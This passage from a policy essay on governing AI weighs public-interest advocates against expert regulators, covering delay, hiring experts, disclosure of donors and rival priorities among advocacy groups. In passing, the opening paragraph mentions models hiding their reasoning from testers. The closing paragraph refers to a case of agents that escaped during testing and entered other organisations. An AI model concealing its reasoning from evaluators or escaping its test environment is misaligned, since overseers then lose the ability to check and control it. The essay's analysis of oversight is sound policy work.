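Residents of Porto Alegre could see whether their street needed a drain, but it is much harder for them to tell whether a model can hide its reasoning from testers. The chapter does not work out how co-governance would apply to AI. Its American AI examples are mostly consultations, such as a request for comments that drew 332 replies, and these don't meet the chapter's own three criteria for co-governance. Co-governance fits local uses of AI better, such as a city's choice of software for schools or policing.

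### A strong agency with few outsiders

A government would have good reason to spend its money on inspectors instead and keep outsiders to a minimum. An agency with legal powers and expert staff can act quickly, and an advocate can't make up for a regulator that does not understand the technology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June 2026 that AI regulation should resemble the Federal Aviation Administration's, with mandatory testing and the power to block or reverse a model's release.

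Even skilled staff can grow close to the firms they inspect, as the Federal Aviation Administration's did with Southwest Airlines, and ministers can tell honest staff to be lenient. Utility commissions also have expert staff, yet they allowed utilities lower returns in states with an advocate. A government with very little money should hire inspectors first. Once it has a working regulator, a small advocate's office would probably add more than the same number of extra inspectors, because it would report to different people than the inspectors do.

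### Delay and scarce expertise

AI developers release new models so often that an investigation may outlast the model it concerns. Outsiders should therefore meet the regulator's existing deadlines, and an appeal should not suspend an urgent safety measure. The regulator can also avoid delay by directing its remedies at a developer's testing practices, which change less often than its models. Some decisions would still take longer, and nobody has measured how much delay an AI advocate would cause.

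Few people can evaluate an advanced model, and developers pay them well. A strict ban on industry experience would leave an advocate with hardly anyone to hire. Requiring a year without paid work for any developer, similar to the period the Commission checks for its experts, would be more realistic. The advocate could also share specialists with universities and choose a few important cases, as utility advocates do. Many questions need other skills. A lawyer can ask why a developer waited to notify a victim, and a tenants' group can explain what happens when screening software rejects someone by mistake.

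### Interested donors and rival priorities

Donors can influence which AI risks a group emphasises. Public money reduces this influence but does not end it, since groups will still have private donors. The debate over private overseers shows why disclosure helps. Fathom sponsored SB 813, and Ball was a fellow there when he published his proposal. Ball states this on the first page and also notes that the proposal would cover Anthropic, the company Clark co-founded. These connections don't make the argument wrong, but a regulator that knows about them won't mistake Fathom, Ball and Clark for three independent voices.

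Public-interest groups also disagree about which harms matter most. Some worry mainly about discrimination, surveillance or lost jobs, while others fear that people will lose control of advanced AI. A single advocate has to choose between these concerns when money is short, and would have a reason to favour whichever side had more supporters in the legislature. If the advocate's office published its priorities each year, with reasons, the public could at least see the choice. The fund for other groups should reserve some money for views that the advocate has decided not to argue.

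Disagreement between groups is most useful when the regulator can see what they disagree about. In the case of the escaped agents, one group might want to halt the tests and another might want money for the organisations that the agents entered. The regulator could do both, but it might do neither if the advocate merged the two demands into a general call for "responsible testing".
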